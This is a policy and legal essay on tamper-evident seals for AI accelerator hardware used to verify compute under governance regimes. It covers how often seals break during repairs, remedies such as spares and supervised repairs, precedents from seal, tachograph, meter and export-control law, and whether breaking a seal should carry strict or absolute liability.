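The rack needs the same number of repairs in every row. With separate enclosures, each GPU is exposed only during its own repair. With one enclosure around the rack, every GPU is exposed two to six times a year, mostly because of faults in other GPUs.

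This would undermine a yearly check of a random sample of seals. Most tray enclosures would still have their original seals, but hardly any rack enclosures would. The inspector would have to rely on the records of each opening and resealing.

Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker who defeats a large enclosure gains access to many GPUs at once, and that its larger surface has more room for flaws. Trays look like a sensible compromise, although the fast links between them would then cross the boundary and need encryption. Shared parts are also a problem, because a fault in the wiring behind the trays may require someone to open the rack even when every tray works. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, identify unreliability and backplane downtime as issues with the GB200, a similar Nvidia system. (The backplane is the shared wiring into which the trays plug.)

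At the other extreme, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest putting a small data centre in a sealed shipping container. Inspectors would verify its contents, and a military could then take it to a secret location. Repairs would be awkward, because an inspector supervising them on site would learn the location. The owner would have to send the container back or leave the broken parts inside.

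### Ways to leave the enclosure closed

Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory, so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few have failed. They expect this to be easier in a rack like the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

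If GPUs fail independently, an operator who wants a 95 per cent chance of keeping a 72-GPU rack closed for a year needs five spare GPUs at the 3 per cent failure rate and ten at the 9 per cent rate. That is 7 to 14 per cent of the rack, more than the 5 per cent cost increase that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept if regulation required it. Over three years at the higher rate, about 17 of the 72 GPUs would fail on average. Spare GPUs don't help if a pump or a switch fails.

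Operators already pay for some spare capacity. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra to cover GPU failures, at a cost of more than $1 million a month in their example. If GPU availability improved to 99.9 per cent, they would need only a quarter as much. These estimates are for machines that engineers can reboot, repair and return to service, but engineers can't put repaired parts back into a sealed enclosure.

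An operator who leaves a failed chip inside a sealed enclosure has to show that it is not in use. Otherwise the operator could declare a working accelerator broken and run it secretly. Harack and colleagues suggest that the surrounding hardware might be able to prove that the chip is switched off, perhaps with help from separate measurements such as power use.

Another remedy is to swap whole sealed units. The technician pulls out a faulty tray with its seal intact, inserts a sealed spare and sends the faulty one to a workshop where the verifier can watch the repair. The tray's secrets and seal would have to stay intact in transit, and the verifier would have to register the replacement. Swapping works only if technicians can reach the tray without breaking a larger enclosure around it.

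Training teams already do something similar in software. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open language model trained on 480 GPUs, reports hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use, and when one failed, it moved the work to a spare and restarted from the latest saved copy. Meta also keeps GPUs on standby, because finding a replacement without them can take up to five minutes. Since the broken server can wait in both cases, an operator with enough spares can schedule most repairs for when an inspector is available. Such an operator would find it hard to justify opening a machine without an inspector on the grounds that training could not wait.

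Designers can also put parts that need routine work outside the enclosure, such as power supplies, storage drives, network cables and, if the design carries heat across the boundary, some cooling parts. The benefit looks modest, because drives, power supplies, network switches and cables caused only about 10 per cent of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 job. In the later Meta job, drives, switches, cables and cooling also caused about 10 per cent. These counts leave out faults that didn't stop training, such as one of several fans failing, so the share of repairs may be higher. The network card might have to stay inside, however, because it is one of the parts Petrie and Aarne would use to monitor the accelerator.

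### Repairing under supervision

Some machines will still need opening. Harack and colleagues propose that an inspector from the verifier oversee this work, as well as the original installation. The operator would request a visit when it wanted to replace failed parts or change the equipment. They say more research is needed on how much this would slow a data centre down.

A rough calculation suggests that a large site could have an inspector present at every repair. If a site with 100,000 accelerators has 8 to 25 repairs a day and each takes an hour, one to four inspectors on eight-hour shifts could cover them, or two to eight if they worked in pairs. An operator with spare machines could also save up repairs and do them together. A small site would have fewer repairs but might wait longer for an inspector. A government that refused to host foreign inspectors permanently would need another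 arrangement.

The inspector would check the identities of the faulty part and its replacement, watch the work, and record the new seal before leaving. Each visit would also let the verifier see inside a machine. At the 9 per cent rate, the site would have about 9,000 repairs a year, far more than the 299 random inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding tampering that affects 1 per cent of machines. But repairs are not a random sample, because an operator that had altered a machine could leave it broken rather than report the fault. The verifier would therefore still need to choose some of the machines to inspect.

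How easy the enclosure should be to open also depends on where it is. An unguarded box has to keep an attacker out for as long as the attacker keeps trying. On a guarded and monitored site, it only has to delay the attacker until someone notices, so the designers can give it a door for repairs and don't have to find every weakness in advance. Noticing a break-in is probably much easier than preventing one, and spot checks of the box can support the cameras and guards.

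This argument depends on the cameras being trustworthy and on a serious response when they show a breach. Those conditions are easiest to meet when the site's owner is protecting its own hardware from outsiders. In treaty verification, however, the owner is the party under suspicion, so the verifier would have to receive the camera footage directly, or several parties would have to monitor a shared site together. Under either arrangement, a box that technicians can repair seems better than one that nobody can ever open, because at these failure rates many expensive accelerators would soon sit idle if nobody could repair them.

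### What the remedies leave behind

Spares, swaps and supervision deal mainly with planned repairs. Other measures that require no new technology can make some of the remaining openings rarer. A plainly worded label that says the seal has legal force and gives a number to call should prevent many openings through ignorance. A lock with a different code for each machine would stop a technician from opening rack 41 by mistake instead of rack 14. Replacing seals and batteries before they wear out would reduce false alarms.

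Even so, the operator would need extremely good records. If each rack is opened two to six times a year, an operator can keep unexplained breaks to 2 per cent of racks only by explaining all but about one opening in 110 to 320. To keep them to 0.1 per cent, as in the earlier example with good records, the operator would have to convincingly explain all but one opening in roughly 2,200 to 6,500. Tray enclosures would help, because most of them would not be opened in a given year.

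Some openings will always happen without an inspector present. Firefighters won't wait for one, and a contractor who doesn't know about the seal won't call one. The evidence may also be poorest when the operator most needs it. Suppose a power failure stops the cameras and the cooling, and a technician opens six racks in the dark to check for leaks. An honest operator could offer an account of the failure, a damaged pump and the technician's statement, but so could an operator that had used the failure to alter one of the machines.

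## How does existing law treat people who break seals or disable monitoring devices?

Seals and monitoring devices are already used in other fields, and legislators have tried several ways to separate honest openings from dishonest ones. EU competition officials seal offices overnight during inspections, and electricity companies seal their customers' meters. Lorries in the EU carry a tachograph, which records how long the driver has been at the wheel, and only certain people may remove its seals. US law protects the pollution controls on cars, and governments restrict what foreign buyers may do with exported technology.

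The table compares laws already in force, none of which was written with AI accelerators in mind. The example for electricity meters comes from the Philippines, where a broken seal has unusually clear legal consequences. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, covers tampering with exported AI chips and was close to passing in early December 2026.

| Law | Forbidden act | State of mind required | Exception for repair | Maximum penalty |
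|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition seals (Regulation 1/2003) | Breaking a seal that officials placed during an inspection | Intent or negligence | None | 1% of the company's annual turnover |
| US Clean Air Act (42 USC 7522) | Removing or disabling a vehicle's pollution controls | None before the first sale, knowledge afterwards | Yes, if the controls work properly afterwards | $25,000 per vehicle for manufacturers and dealers, $2,500 for others, before inflation |
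| EU tachographs (Regulation 165/2014) | Removing a seal except for a permitted purpose | Each member state decides | Yes, with a written record and a new seal within seven days | Each member state decides |
| Philippine electricity meters (Republic Act 7832) | Stealing electricity, for example by tampering with a meter | A broken seal counts as initial evidence of the offence | None | 12 years in prison and a fine |
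| US export controls (50 USC 4819) | Breaking an export rule or a licence condition | None for civil penalties, wilfulness for crimes | Some replacement parts need no individual licence | Civil: $300,000 before inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |

### A displaced seal in Munich

The leading case on broken seals is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012). It began in May 2006, when officials of the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, inspected the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company, without notice. At the end of the first day they put documents in an office, locked the door and stuck a seal across the door and its frame. The seal was a plastic film about the size of a playing card, of a type that shows the word "VOID" when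 somebody peels it off and still shows it after they press the film back into place.

When the officials returned the next morning, the seal was still on the door, but it had moved about two millimetres and the VOID marks were showing. The officials had taken the key with them, but according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 20 other keys turned out to be in circulation. Nobody had copied or catalogued the documents, so, as Redondo points out on a King's College London blog, nobody could establish whether any had been removed.

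Regulation 1/2003 allows the European Commission to fine a company if seals "have been broken", whether intentionally or negligently. It does not require the Commission to identify who broke them.

E.ON denied that anyone had opened the door. *Breaching the seal*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, reports that E.ON suggested somebody had wiped the seal with a damp cloth and a cleaning product, or that the seal had come partly loose because it had not stuck properly. E.ON also pointed to vibrations and to the age of the film, which was past the manufacturer's recommended storage life. An operator with an unexplained broken seal on a server would probably offer similar explanations.

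The Commission accepted that it had to prove the breach, but it considered the seal's condition sufficient proof because the seal showed all the typical signs of having been broken. It assumed that, except through a force of nature, a seal comes off only when somebody deliberately removes it. In January 2008 it fined E.ON €38 million, the first fine for a broken seal under the Regulation. The inspection never led to a finding that E.ON had broken the competition rules themselves.

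E.ON lost both of its appeals. The General Court held in 2010 that the Commission was entitled to treat the breach as at least negligent. Agence Europe's *E.ON fine for breaking seal upheld* (2010) explains that the company knew what the seal meant and the consequences of breaking it, so it had to take all necessary measures to prevent tampering. On this reasoning, a company can be liable even if nobody finds out who broke the seal.

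In its second appeal, E.ON argued that the General Court had reversed the burden of proof and ignored the presumption of innocence. The Court of Justice disagreed. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2012), the Commission had relied on a body of evidence to establish the breach, so E.ON then had to challenge that evidence. E.ON had to prove that any circumstance it raised existed and that it cast doubt on the Commission's evidence, unless the Commission's own conduct had made this impossible to prove. For example, E.ON had to show not only that the film was old but also that its age made the VOID marks unreliable.

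The Court also upheld the fine. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, it held that a breach of seal is "particularly serious by its own nature", so it made no difference whether anyone had opened the door. The fine was about 0.14 per cent of E.ON's turnover, a seventh of the maximum of about €270 million. The court's advocate general, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, had found that the General Court did not fully review whether the fine was proportionate. Agence Europe's *Broken seal advocate general proposes General Court ruling be annulled* reported his recommendation to annul that court's ruling, but the judges did not follow it.

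The Commission's next fine for a broken seal went to Suez Environnement and its subsidiary Lyonnaise des Eaux, a water company. In April 2010 officials sealed an office at Lyonnaise des Eaux's Paris headquarters and found the seal broken the next morning. The companies admitted the breach, said an employee had broken the seal by accident, and cooperated immediately. The Commission did not accept the accident as a defence. It found at least negligence and in 2011 fined the companies €8 million, roughly 0.06 per cent of Suez Environnement's turnover. Their cooperation is probably part of the reason the percentage was lower than E.ON's 0.14 per cent, but the Commission has no fixed formula for these fines.

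Applying the reasoning in *E.ON* directly to data centres would be risky, because the Munich seal was in place for only one night. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a seal has a 2 per cent chance per year of breaking for an innocent reason that nobody can explain. Its chance of doing so on any given night is only about 1 in 18,000, so a seal that breaks on the one night when it protects evidence is very suspicious. A seal on a server might stay in place for a year among thousands of others, and some of them would break innocently.

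The short period also explains why the Regulation can work without an exception for repairs, since a company can usually leave an office locked until the officials return in the morning. An operator with a leaking rack cannot wait until the next annual inspection to fix it.

### Removing one part to repair another

The US Clean Air Act forbids anyone to remove or disable the parts of a vehicle that limit its pollution, such as the catalytic converter. Until the first buyer takes delivery of a new vehicle, doing so is unlawful whatever the person knew. After that, the government must prove that the person did it knowingly.

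In US law, "knowingly" ordinarily means that people know what they are doing, not that they know it is illegal. If a similar rule protected the seals on servers, a technician who removed a seal after mistaking it for a warranty sticker might have a defence, but one who recognised the seal and did not know about the rule probably would not. Clear labels would help technicians avoid this mistake and help prosecutors show that a technician had recognised the seal.

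The Act also forbids anyone to make, sell or install a part whose principal effect is to bypass the pollution controls, if they know or should know that buyers will use it for this purpose. "Should know" is close to a negligence standard, so a seller cannot escape liability by not asking how buyers will use the part.

The repair exception lets mechanics remove a pollution control to repair or replace it. They may also remove it temporarily when this is necessary to repair something else, as long as they put it back when they finish. In both cases the control must work properly afterwards. For example, a mechanic may take off a catalytic converter to reach a broken part, but must put it back even if the car runs without it.

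The same rule would allow an operator to open an enclosure, replace a faulty accelerator and close it again. But it is harder to check that an enclosure is "working properly" than to check a catalytic converter, because a garage can measure the exhaust after the repair, whereas a new seal on a server shows only that nobody has opened the server since the technician closed it. The seal would not reveal a device hidden inside. The rule would therefore also need to require someone independent to inspect the inside before it is resealed.

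The Clean Air Act originally set penalties per vehicle of $25,000 for manufacturers and dealers and $2,500 for anyone else, and inflation adjustments have more than doubled both. Another section of the Act, 42 USC 7413, makes it a crime to knowingly tamper with a monitoring device that the Act requires, punishable by up to two years in prison.

A penalty for each machine suits a rule about large training runs because the total rises with the scale of the cheating, but the amounts in the Clean Air Act would be too low. In the earlier example of a forbidden run on 5,000 altered accelerators, $2,500 each would total $12.5 million, or roughly $30 million after inflation. E.ON paid more than that, €38 million, over a single broken seal. A company that expected to gain $100 million from the run would still cheat under the Clean Air Act's amounts, even if it were certain to be caught.

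### Seals that a mechanic may break

Tachographs are probably the closest existing match to sealed AI hardware. A haulage company owns the lorry, always has physical access to the tachograph, and may want to hide how long its drivers have worked. The tachograph and the parts of the lorry around it also need maintenance.

Under EU Regulation 165/2014, only approved workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers may install a tachograph. They check that it works and then seal it, and each seal carries a mark that identifies who applied it. A workshop must inspect the tachograph, including its seals, at least every two years.

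The Regulation lists the reasons for which someone may remove or break a seal:

- An approved fitter or workshop may do so to repair, maintain or recalibrate the tachograph.
- A trained control officer may do so during an inspection.
- Someone repairing or modifying the vehicle may do so if the work affects the seal.

After a vehicle repair of this kind, the lorry must carry a written statement giving the date and time the seal was broken and the reason for removing it. The Commission introduced a standard form for this statement in 2017. An approved fitter or workshop must check and calibrate the tachograph, then replace the seal without undue delay and within seven days. If the tachograph stops working, the driver must record working hours by hand until it is repaired.

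The Regulation separately prohibits any manipulation that could falsify, suppress or destroy the recorded data, as well as carrying a device in the vehicle that could be used to do so. It therefore distinguishes removing a seal for a permitted repair from interfering with the record that the seal protects.

The Regulation leaves penalties to the member states, which must make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Member states can also decide what state of mind an offence requires. In Britain, where the law developed from the same European rules, the Transport Act 1968 makes it an offence to use a lorry with a tachograph that does not meet the rules, including those on seals. People accused because a seal was not intact have a defence if they can prove that they could not have avoided the break, that it had not yet been reasonably practicable for an approved workshop to replace the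 seal, and that they were otherwise using the tachograph properly. Forging or altering a seal with intent to deceive is a separate, more serious offence that carries up to two years in prison.

This defence would help a data centre in the emergencies described earlier. If coolant leaked inside a rack at night, the operator could open the rack, record the time and the reason, and ask for a new seal the next day. The defence would be much harder to use if a trolley hit a rack door, because better training or a wider aisle could have prevented the accident.

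The written statement is the weakest part of the system, because whoever removes the seal writes it and a dishonest company can give a false explanation. Roadside inspectors can compare the statement with other evidence, such as an invoice from a garage or the lorry's condition. The cameras, access logs and signed seal records described earlier could provide similar checks in a data centre.

Seven days would also be a long time to leave accelerators unsealed. A driver without a working tachograph can break the rules on driving hours for a week, but only in one lorry. If a power failure damaged the seals on a thousand racks at once, the operator would have a week of unmonitored access to 72,000 GPUs. A rule for AI hardware might therefore allow less time when many seals break together, or require the operator to keep the affected machines off until someone has resealed them.

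### When a broken seal counts as evidence of theft

Tampering with an electricity meter is hard to prove because customers usually do it at home, where nobody sees them, and a damaged seal may be the only evidence by the time an inspector comes. Some legislatures therefore allow a court to presume guilt from the state of the meter unless the customer provides evidence to the contrary.

The Philippines has one of the clearest examples. Republic Act 7832, passed in 1994, lists a "tampered, broken, or fake seal on the meter" among the circumstances that are prima facie evidence of illegal use of electricity, meaning evidence that is enough to support a case unless the accused answers it. The presumption applies to whoever benefited from the electricity. It allows the electricity company to cut off the supply after giving notice, and a prosecutor to begin proceedings. A court can impose six to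 twelve years in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 pesos, or both.

The presumption under the Act applies only if a police officer or an authorised representative of the energy regulator personally witnesses the discovery. In *Quisumbing v Manila Electric Company* (2002), the company's own inspectors had found signs of tampering on a family's meter and cut off the electricity the same day. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the company could not rely on the presumption because no such witness had been present. It awarded the family damages but also ordered them to pay for electricity that the meter had not recorded.

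The same safeguard would make it harder for a rival state's inspectors to frame an operator, because they could not easily make a false report of damage in front of a neutral witness. However, a witness who is present when the damage is discovered cannot rule out that somebody broke the seal on an earlier visit.

The Philippine presumption goes further than *E.ON*. In *E.ON*, the Commission had to prove that somebody had broken the seal, and the company was liable because it had at least failed to protect it. Under the Philippine law, the broken seal is evidence that the customer stole electricity. California's Penal Code is narrower. It lets a jury infer that a customer meant to steal only if the meter has been altered, tampered with or bypassed so that it measures wrongly or not at all, so a torn seal on an accurate meter would not be enough.

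California's approach is better suited to AI hardware. In the earlier example with poor maintenance records, a presumption of tampering based on the seal alone would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time, and most operators would lack the records needed to rebut it. A presumption would be more reasonable if it required a second sign of tampering, such as an undeclared cable, a missing accelerator or a gap in the camera footage.

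### Export controls and liability without fault

US export controls already apply to advanced AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it unlawful to violate the Act, its regulations or the conditions of a licence, or to cause someone else to do so. The Act regulates where goods go and who uses them, so opening a server is not in itself a violation. However, the Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence, so it could in principle require the buyer to keep a seal intact.

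The Act sets both civil and criminal penalties. The department can impose a civil penalty without proving intent or carelessness, so a company that ships chips in the honest but mistaken belief that it needs no licence can still have to pay. A federal appeals court read an earlier export law the same way in *Iran Air v Kugelman* (1993). The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation, which rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $200 million shipment of servers, the maximum would be $400 million. A criminal conviction requires proof that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means that they knew their conduct was unlawful.

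Fault still affects the size of a civil penalty. Under the department's guidelines, the penalty depends partly on whether the violator acted wilfully or recklessly, how good its compliance programme was and whether it reported the violation voluntarily. A careful company that reports its own mistake may pay little or nothing, even though it is liable.

Export law's allowances for repairs mainly cover shipping parts. An exporter can send certain replacement parts without an individual licence, generally one new part for each old one and only for equipment it exported lawfully. This would help an operator abroad obtain a replacement accelerator, but it does not settle whether the operator may break a seal to install it.

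### What the Chip Security Act would change

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to countries such as China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. It would require exporters to protect these chips with a "chip security mechanism" that allows officials to check whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. In June, Huizenga (2026) submitted a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It lists periodic on-site audits, declarations by a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for, and remote location checks like those described earlier. Commerce could also accept other methods. A company that makes such a declaration would have to keep secure control of its chips, including during repairs it carries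 out or directly supervises.

The duty to report tampering has weakened as the bill has moved through Congress. The text Congress published in 2025 required anyone with an export licence for the chips to report promptly if they obtained credible information about tampering, which included efforts to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent the security mechanism. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that instead directed the Commerce Department to write a reporting rule. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version as saying the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule only "may include" one.

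If Commerce wrote such a rule, it would require a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. The rule would have to account for a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism, so an operator whose location check failed because of a broken network link could fix the link before anyone had to report the failure. The June text does not specify the length of that period or exactly who would have to report. Under it, the department must ask the public which categories of people the requirements should cover.

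Violating the Act, or any regulation or licence under it, would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act. An exporter that failed to file a required report could therefore face a civil penalty even if it was not at fault, and criminal charges if it acted wilfully.

The June text contains no separate offence of tampering. It could penalise an exporter for not reporting a disabled mechanism, but it would not expressly penalise the user who disabled it. Users could still be liable, because Commerce could ban tampering in its regulations or licence terms, and existing law already applies to anyone who diverts chips or causes an exporter to break the rules. But if a user opened a server out of curiosity, diverted nothing and had agreed to no licence condition about seals, they would probably not have broken any part of the bill.

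The bill would also do little to put sealed enclosures on AI chips. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, and it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Within two years, Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering, including how much it would cost an attacker to defeat them on a large scale. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms, but Rehman calculates that this might not happen until about four years after the Act became law.

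The committee voted 42 to 0 in March to advance the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November the Act was part of the Senate's version of the defence bill, although The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill amid* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*. They also said that the Act had changed very little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, so its reporting provisions could still differ from those in the June version.

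Supporters see the Chip Security Act mainly as a way to enforce existing rules. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the US needs confidence that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill for similar reasons.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mechanisms the bill would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this warning in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and compares the bill with restrictions on US satellites in the 1990s, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New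 Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location checks could give attackers new ways to break into the chips. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. She points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to prepare for them.

The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weaker. Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor in the House, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November, though, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its location-tracking software. This is evidence that software can track chips' locations, but not that it would keep working if a determined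 owner opened the server.

The Act would also give officials no way to disable a chip they found in the wrong country. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

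## Should an opening be punished whatever the intent?

Laws on seals and monitoring devices differ on what a prosecutor must prove. The European Commission can fine a company for a seal that broke through carelessness, while Britain's most serious tachograph offence requires an intent to deceive. Anyone who writes a rule for sealed AI hardware will have to choose between such standards, knowing that most openings will be repairs. Courts have argued about this choice since the nineteenth century, but mostly in cases about pollution, food, drugs and weapons, so we can only infer how their arguments apply to accelerators.

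### Three kinds of offence

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) gives the clearest account of the options. In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company called Cherokee to dispose of its rubbish. Cherokee buried some freshwater springs and piled rubbish on top until the heap came within twenty feet of a creek and polluted it. A court convicted Cherokee, and the authorities also charged the city, which had taken no part in the dumping. The law the city was accused of breaking did not mention intent.

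Courts had tended to see only two possibilities in such cases. Either the prosecutor had to prove a guilty mind, or the defendant was guilty simply because the forbidden thing had happened. Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, recognised three categories:

- For offences that require full proof of fault, the prosecutor must prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Carelessness is not enough.
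- For offences of strict liability, the prosecutor has to prove only the act. Defendants can avoid liability by proving that they probably took all reasonable care, or that they reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. This is the defence of due diligence.
- For offences of absolute liability, the act is enough, and no amount of care is a defence.

Suppose a technician with a repair order for rack 14 opens rack 41 by mistake. If the offence requires full proof of fault, the operator is not guilty, because the technician thought it was the right rack. Under strict liability, the operator is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent such mistakes, for instance with clear labels and a different lock code for each rack. Under absolute liability, the operator is guilty even if it took that care.

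The court put regulatory offences such as pollution in the middle category by default. An offence falls in the first category if the statute uses a word like "knowingly", and in the third only if the legislature has clearly decided that it should. The city had offered no evidence that it had taken care, so the court ordered a new trial where the city could present some.

Strantz describes in *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* how Canadian courts, legislatures and industry later adopted and developed the middle category. Most Canadian regulatory offences now fall into it, according to *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences*.

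### Does control of the building justify liability?

One argument for strict liability is that the operator controls access to the hardware. The operator chooses the locks, trains the technicians, writes the repair procedures and decides how many spare machines to keep. The verifier usually controls none of these. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar reason why regulatory offences often don't require intent. People who break such rules by accident can usually avoid doing so with no more care than society might reasonably expect of them.

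An operator can't necessarily escape this argument by hiring somebody else to do the work. In the Canadian case, the test was whether the defendant could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution occurred. The court thought a householder would probably not be liable if the collector dumped their rubbish in a river, but that a large corporation that gave its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced contractor would probably be in a very different position. A company that runs a data centre looks much more like the corporation.

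But firefighters may break a seal, or another tenant's staff may open the wrong rack, and it seems unfair to punish an operator who could not have prevented this. The Supreme Court of Canada quotes an English judge who described such punishment as "pouncing on the most convenient victim".

This objection is serious against absolute liability but much weaker against strict liability with a due-diligence defence, which lets the operator show that the opening was beyond its control. Some unfairness remains, because a blameless operator may be unable to prove its innocence. In the earlier example of a power failure, the cameras that could have cleared an honest operator had stopped. Kehoe's *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences* reports that the Ontario Court of Appeal once held that making defendants prove their own diligence violates the presumption of innocence. Justice Dickson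 had defended that burden in 1978, arguing that the alternative, absolute liability, gives defendants no defence at all.

### What if intent is too hard to prove?

A verifier who finds a broken seal cannot know what the technician was thinking, and most of the relevant records belong to the operator. *Morissette* recounts an English case from 1846 that raised a similar problem, in which a dealer possessed adulterated tobacco without knowing it was adulterated. The judge accepted that an innocent man might suffer, but thought that requiring officers to prove knowledge in every case would cause greater public inconvenience, because they could very seldom prove it.

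Justice Dickson called it virtually impossible to prove wrongful intention in most regulatory cases. Usually only the defendant knows what it did to prevent a breach, especially if it is a large and complex corporation. This difficulty is a good reason to make the operator explain an opening, but it does not justify ignoring the explanation.

Absolute liability could also make the evidence worse. If a technician accidentally tears a seal with a trolley, reporting it leads only to a fine, so the operator may do better to press the seal back into place and hope that the inspectors choose other machines. The verifier would then lose prompt reports of accidents, and an operator who had hidden an accidental tear would look much like one who had cheated.

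In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan similarly expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage companies that develop AI models from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he doubts that any change to the liability rules could adequately solve this. He is writing about compensation for harm caused by AI models, not penalties for breaking seals. But if he is right, even a due-diligence defence would leave operators with some reason not to report an accident, because reporting it would still expose them to an investigation.

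### How much does the possible harm matter?

Hidden tampering could do great harm. Someone who secretly alters a monitoring device might conceal a forbidden training run, and nobody can reliably recall a model once a thief has copied its weights. The law sometimes imposes strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the factors that US courts consider: how great the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how common and valuable to society the activity is.

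Opening a server does not fit this category well. Reasonable care can greatly reduce the risk, and repairs are useful and very common in data centres. The main danger is what the operator might do with the accelerators afterwards.

*Morissette* contains a better argument for strict liability. Many regulatory violations injure nobody directly but weaken controls that society considers essential, whatever the violator intended. An unrecorded opening fits this description well. After someone opens a sealed machine unobserved, the verifier can no longer rely fully on its records, even if whoever opened it only replaced a fan. But a large fine would not restore the lost assurance, which mainly justifies making the operator pay to have the machine inspected and resealed.

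A fine large enough to reflect the harm from tampering could also deter operators from making necessary repairs. A technician who notices a coolant leak might wait for a lawyer's advice while the leak damages the equipment below. Operators might also leave broken accelerators switched off. At the failure rates estimated earlier, a site with 100,000 accelerators would then lose the use of 3,000 to 9,000 in the first year.

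### Would a clear rule make operators more careful?

An operator that expects to pay for every broken seal has a strong reason to prevent breaks. It might widen an aisle, keep more spare machines or use stronger seals, even if no court would have required these precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue more generally that strict liability gives AI developers an especially clear incentive to do more for safety than regulations require, because following the regulations does not protect them from liability.

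The Supreme Court of Canada was unconvinced by a similar argument. It found no evidence that absolute liability leads to greater care, and asked why someone already taking every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that the extra care would not be a defence. It also worried that convicting careful people would make them and others cynical about the law.

The economic answer to the court's question is that extra precautions can still prevent the accident and so avoid the fine. This has some force for sealed hardware, where the operator could do many things to prevent accidental breaks. But it does not apply to good record-keeping, because under absolute liability a record that fully explains a broken seal does not reduce the fine. In the earlier example, good records made a broken seal about eleven times more likely to mean cheating, so a rule that removes an operator's reason to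 keep them would make seals less useful.

Absolute liability is also very harsh when seals fail by themselves. If each unexplained break carried a $10 million fine, the honest site in the earlier example, which had about 40 a year, would owe about $400 million a year without having cheated. The operator might even be paying for the verifier's poor choice of seals.

Supporters also argue that a rule without excuses saves time in court. Justice Dickson thought the saving was small, because judges hear evidence of due diligence anyway at sentencing.

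### Why US courts hesitate to drop intent

US courts generally presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, even if the statute does not mention one. *Morissette* is a leading example. In December 1948, a scrap collector named Morissette took three tons of used practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. The casings had been rusting in heaps. He took them in broad daylight and later told investigators he had thought they were abandoned.

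The trial judge refused to let the jury consider this belief, ruling that Morissette had intended to take the casings and that the act itself showed criminal intent. Morissette was sentenced to two months in prison or a $200 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft had traditionally required intent and Congress had not clearly removed that requirement. The Court also held that the jury had to judge Morissette's intent from all the circumstances, including his openness and candour, and could not infer it from the taking alone.

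This reasoning, applied to seals, would distinguish between two technicians who both opened a server deliberately. One worked in front of a camera, logged the opening and kept the broken seal for the inspector, which suggests a repair. The other glued the seal back together and deleted the log entry, which suggests a cover-up.

The court added that Morissette could still have been liable in a civil case, where good faith is generally no defence to taking someone else's property. A person can therefore owe damages for a mistake without being convicted of a crime.

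The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) comes closer to the problem of a seal that fails by itself. At Harold Staples's home, federal agents found a rifle that somebody had modified to fire automatically. Possessing such a gun without registering it was a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial court told the jury that the government did not have to prove he knew it could fire automatically. He received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

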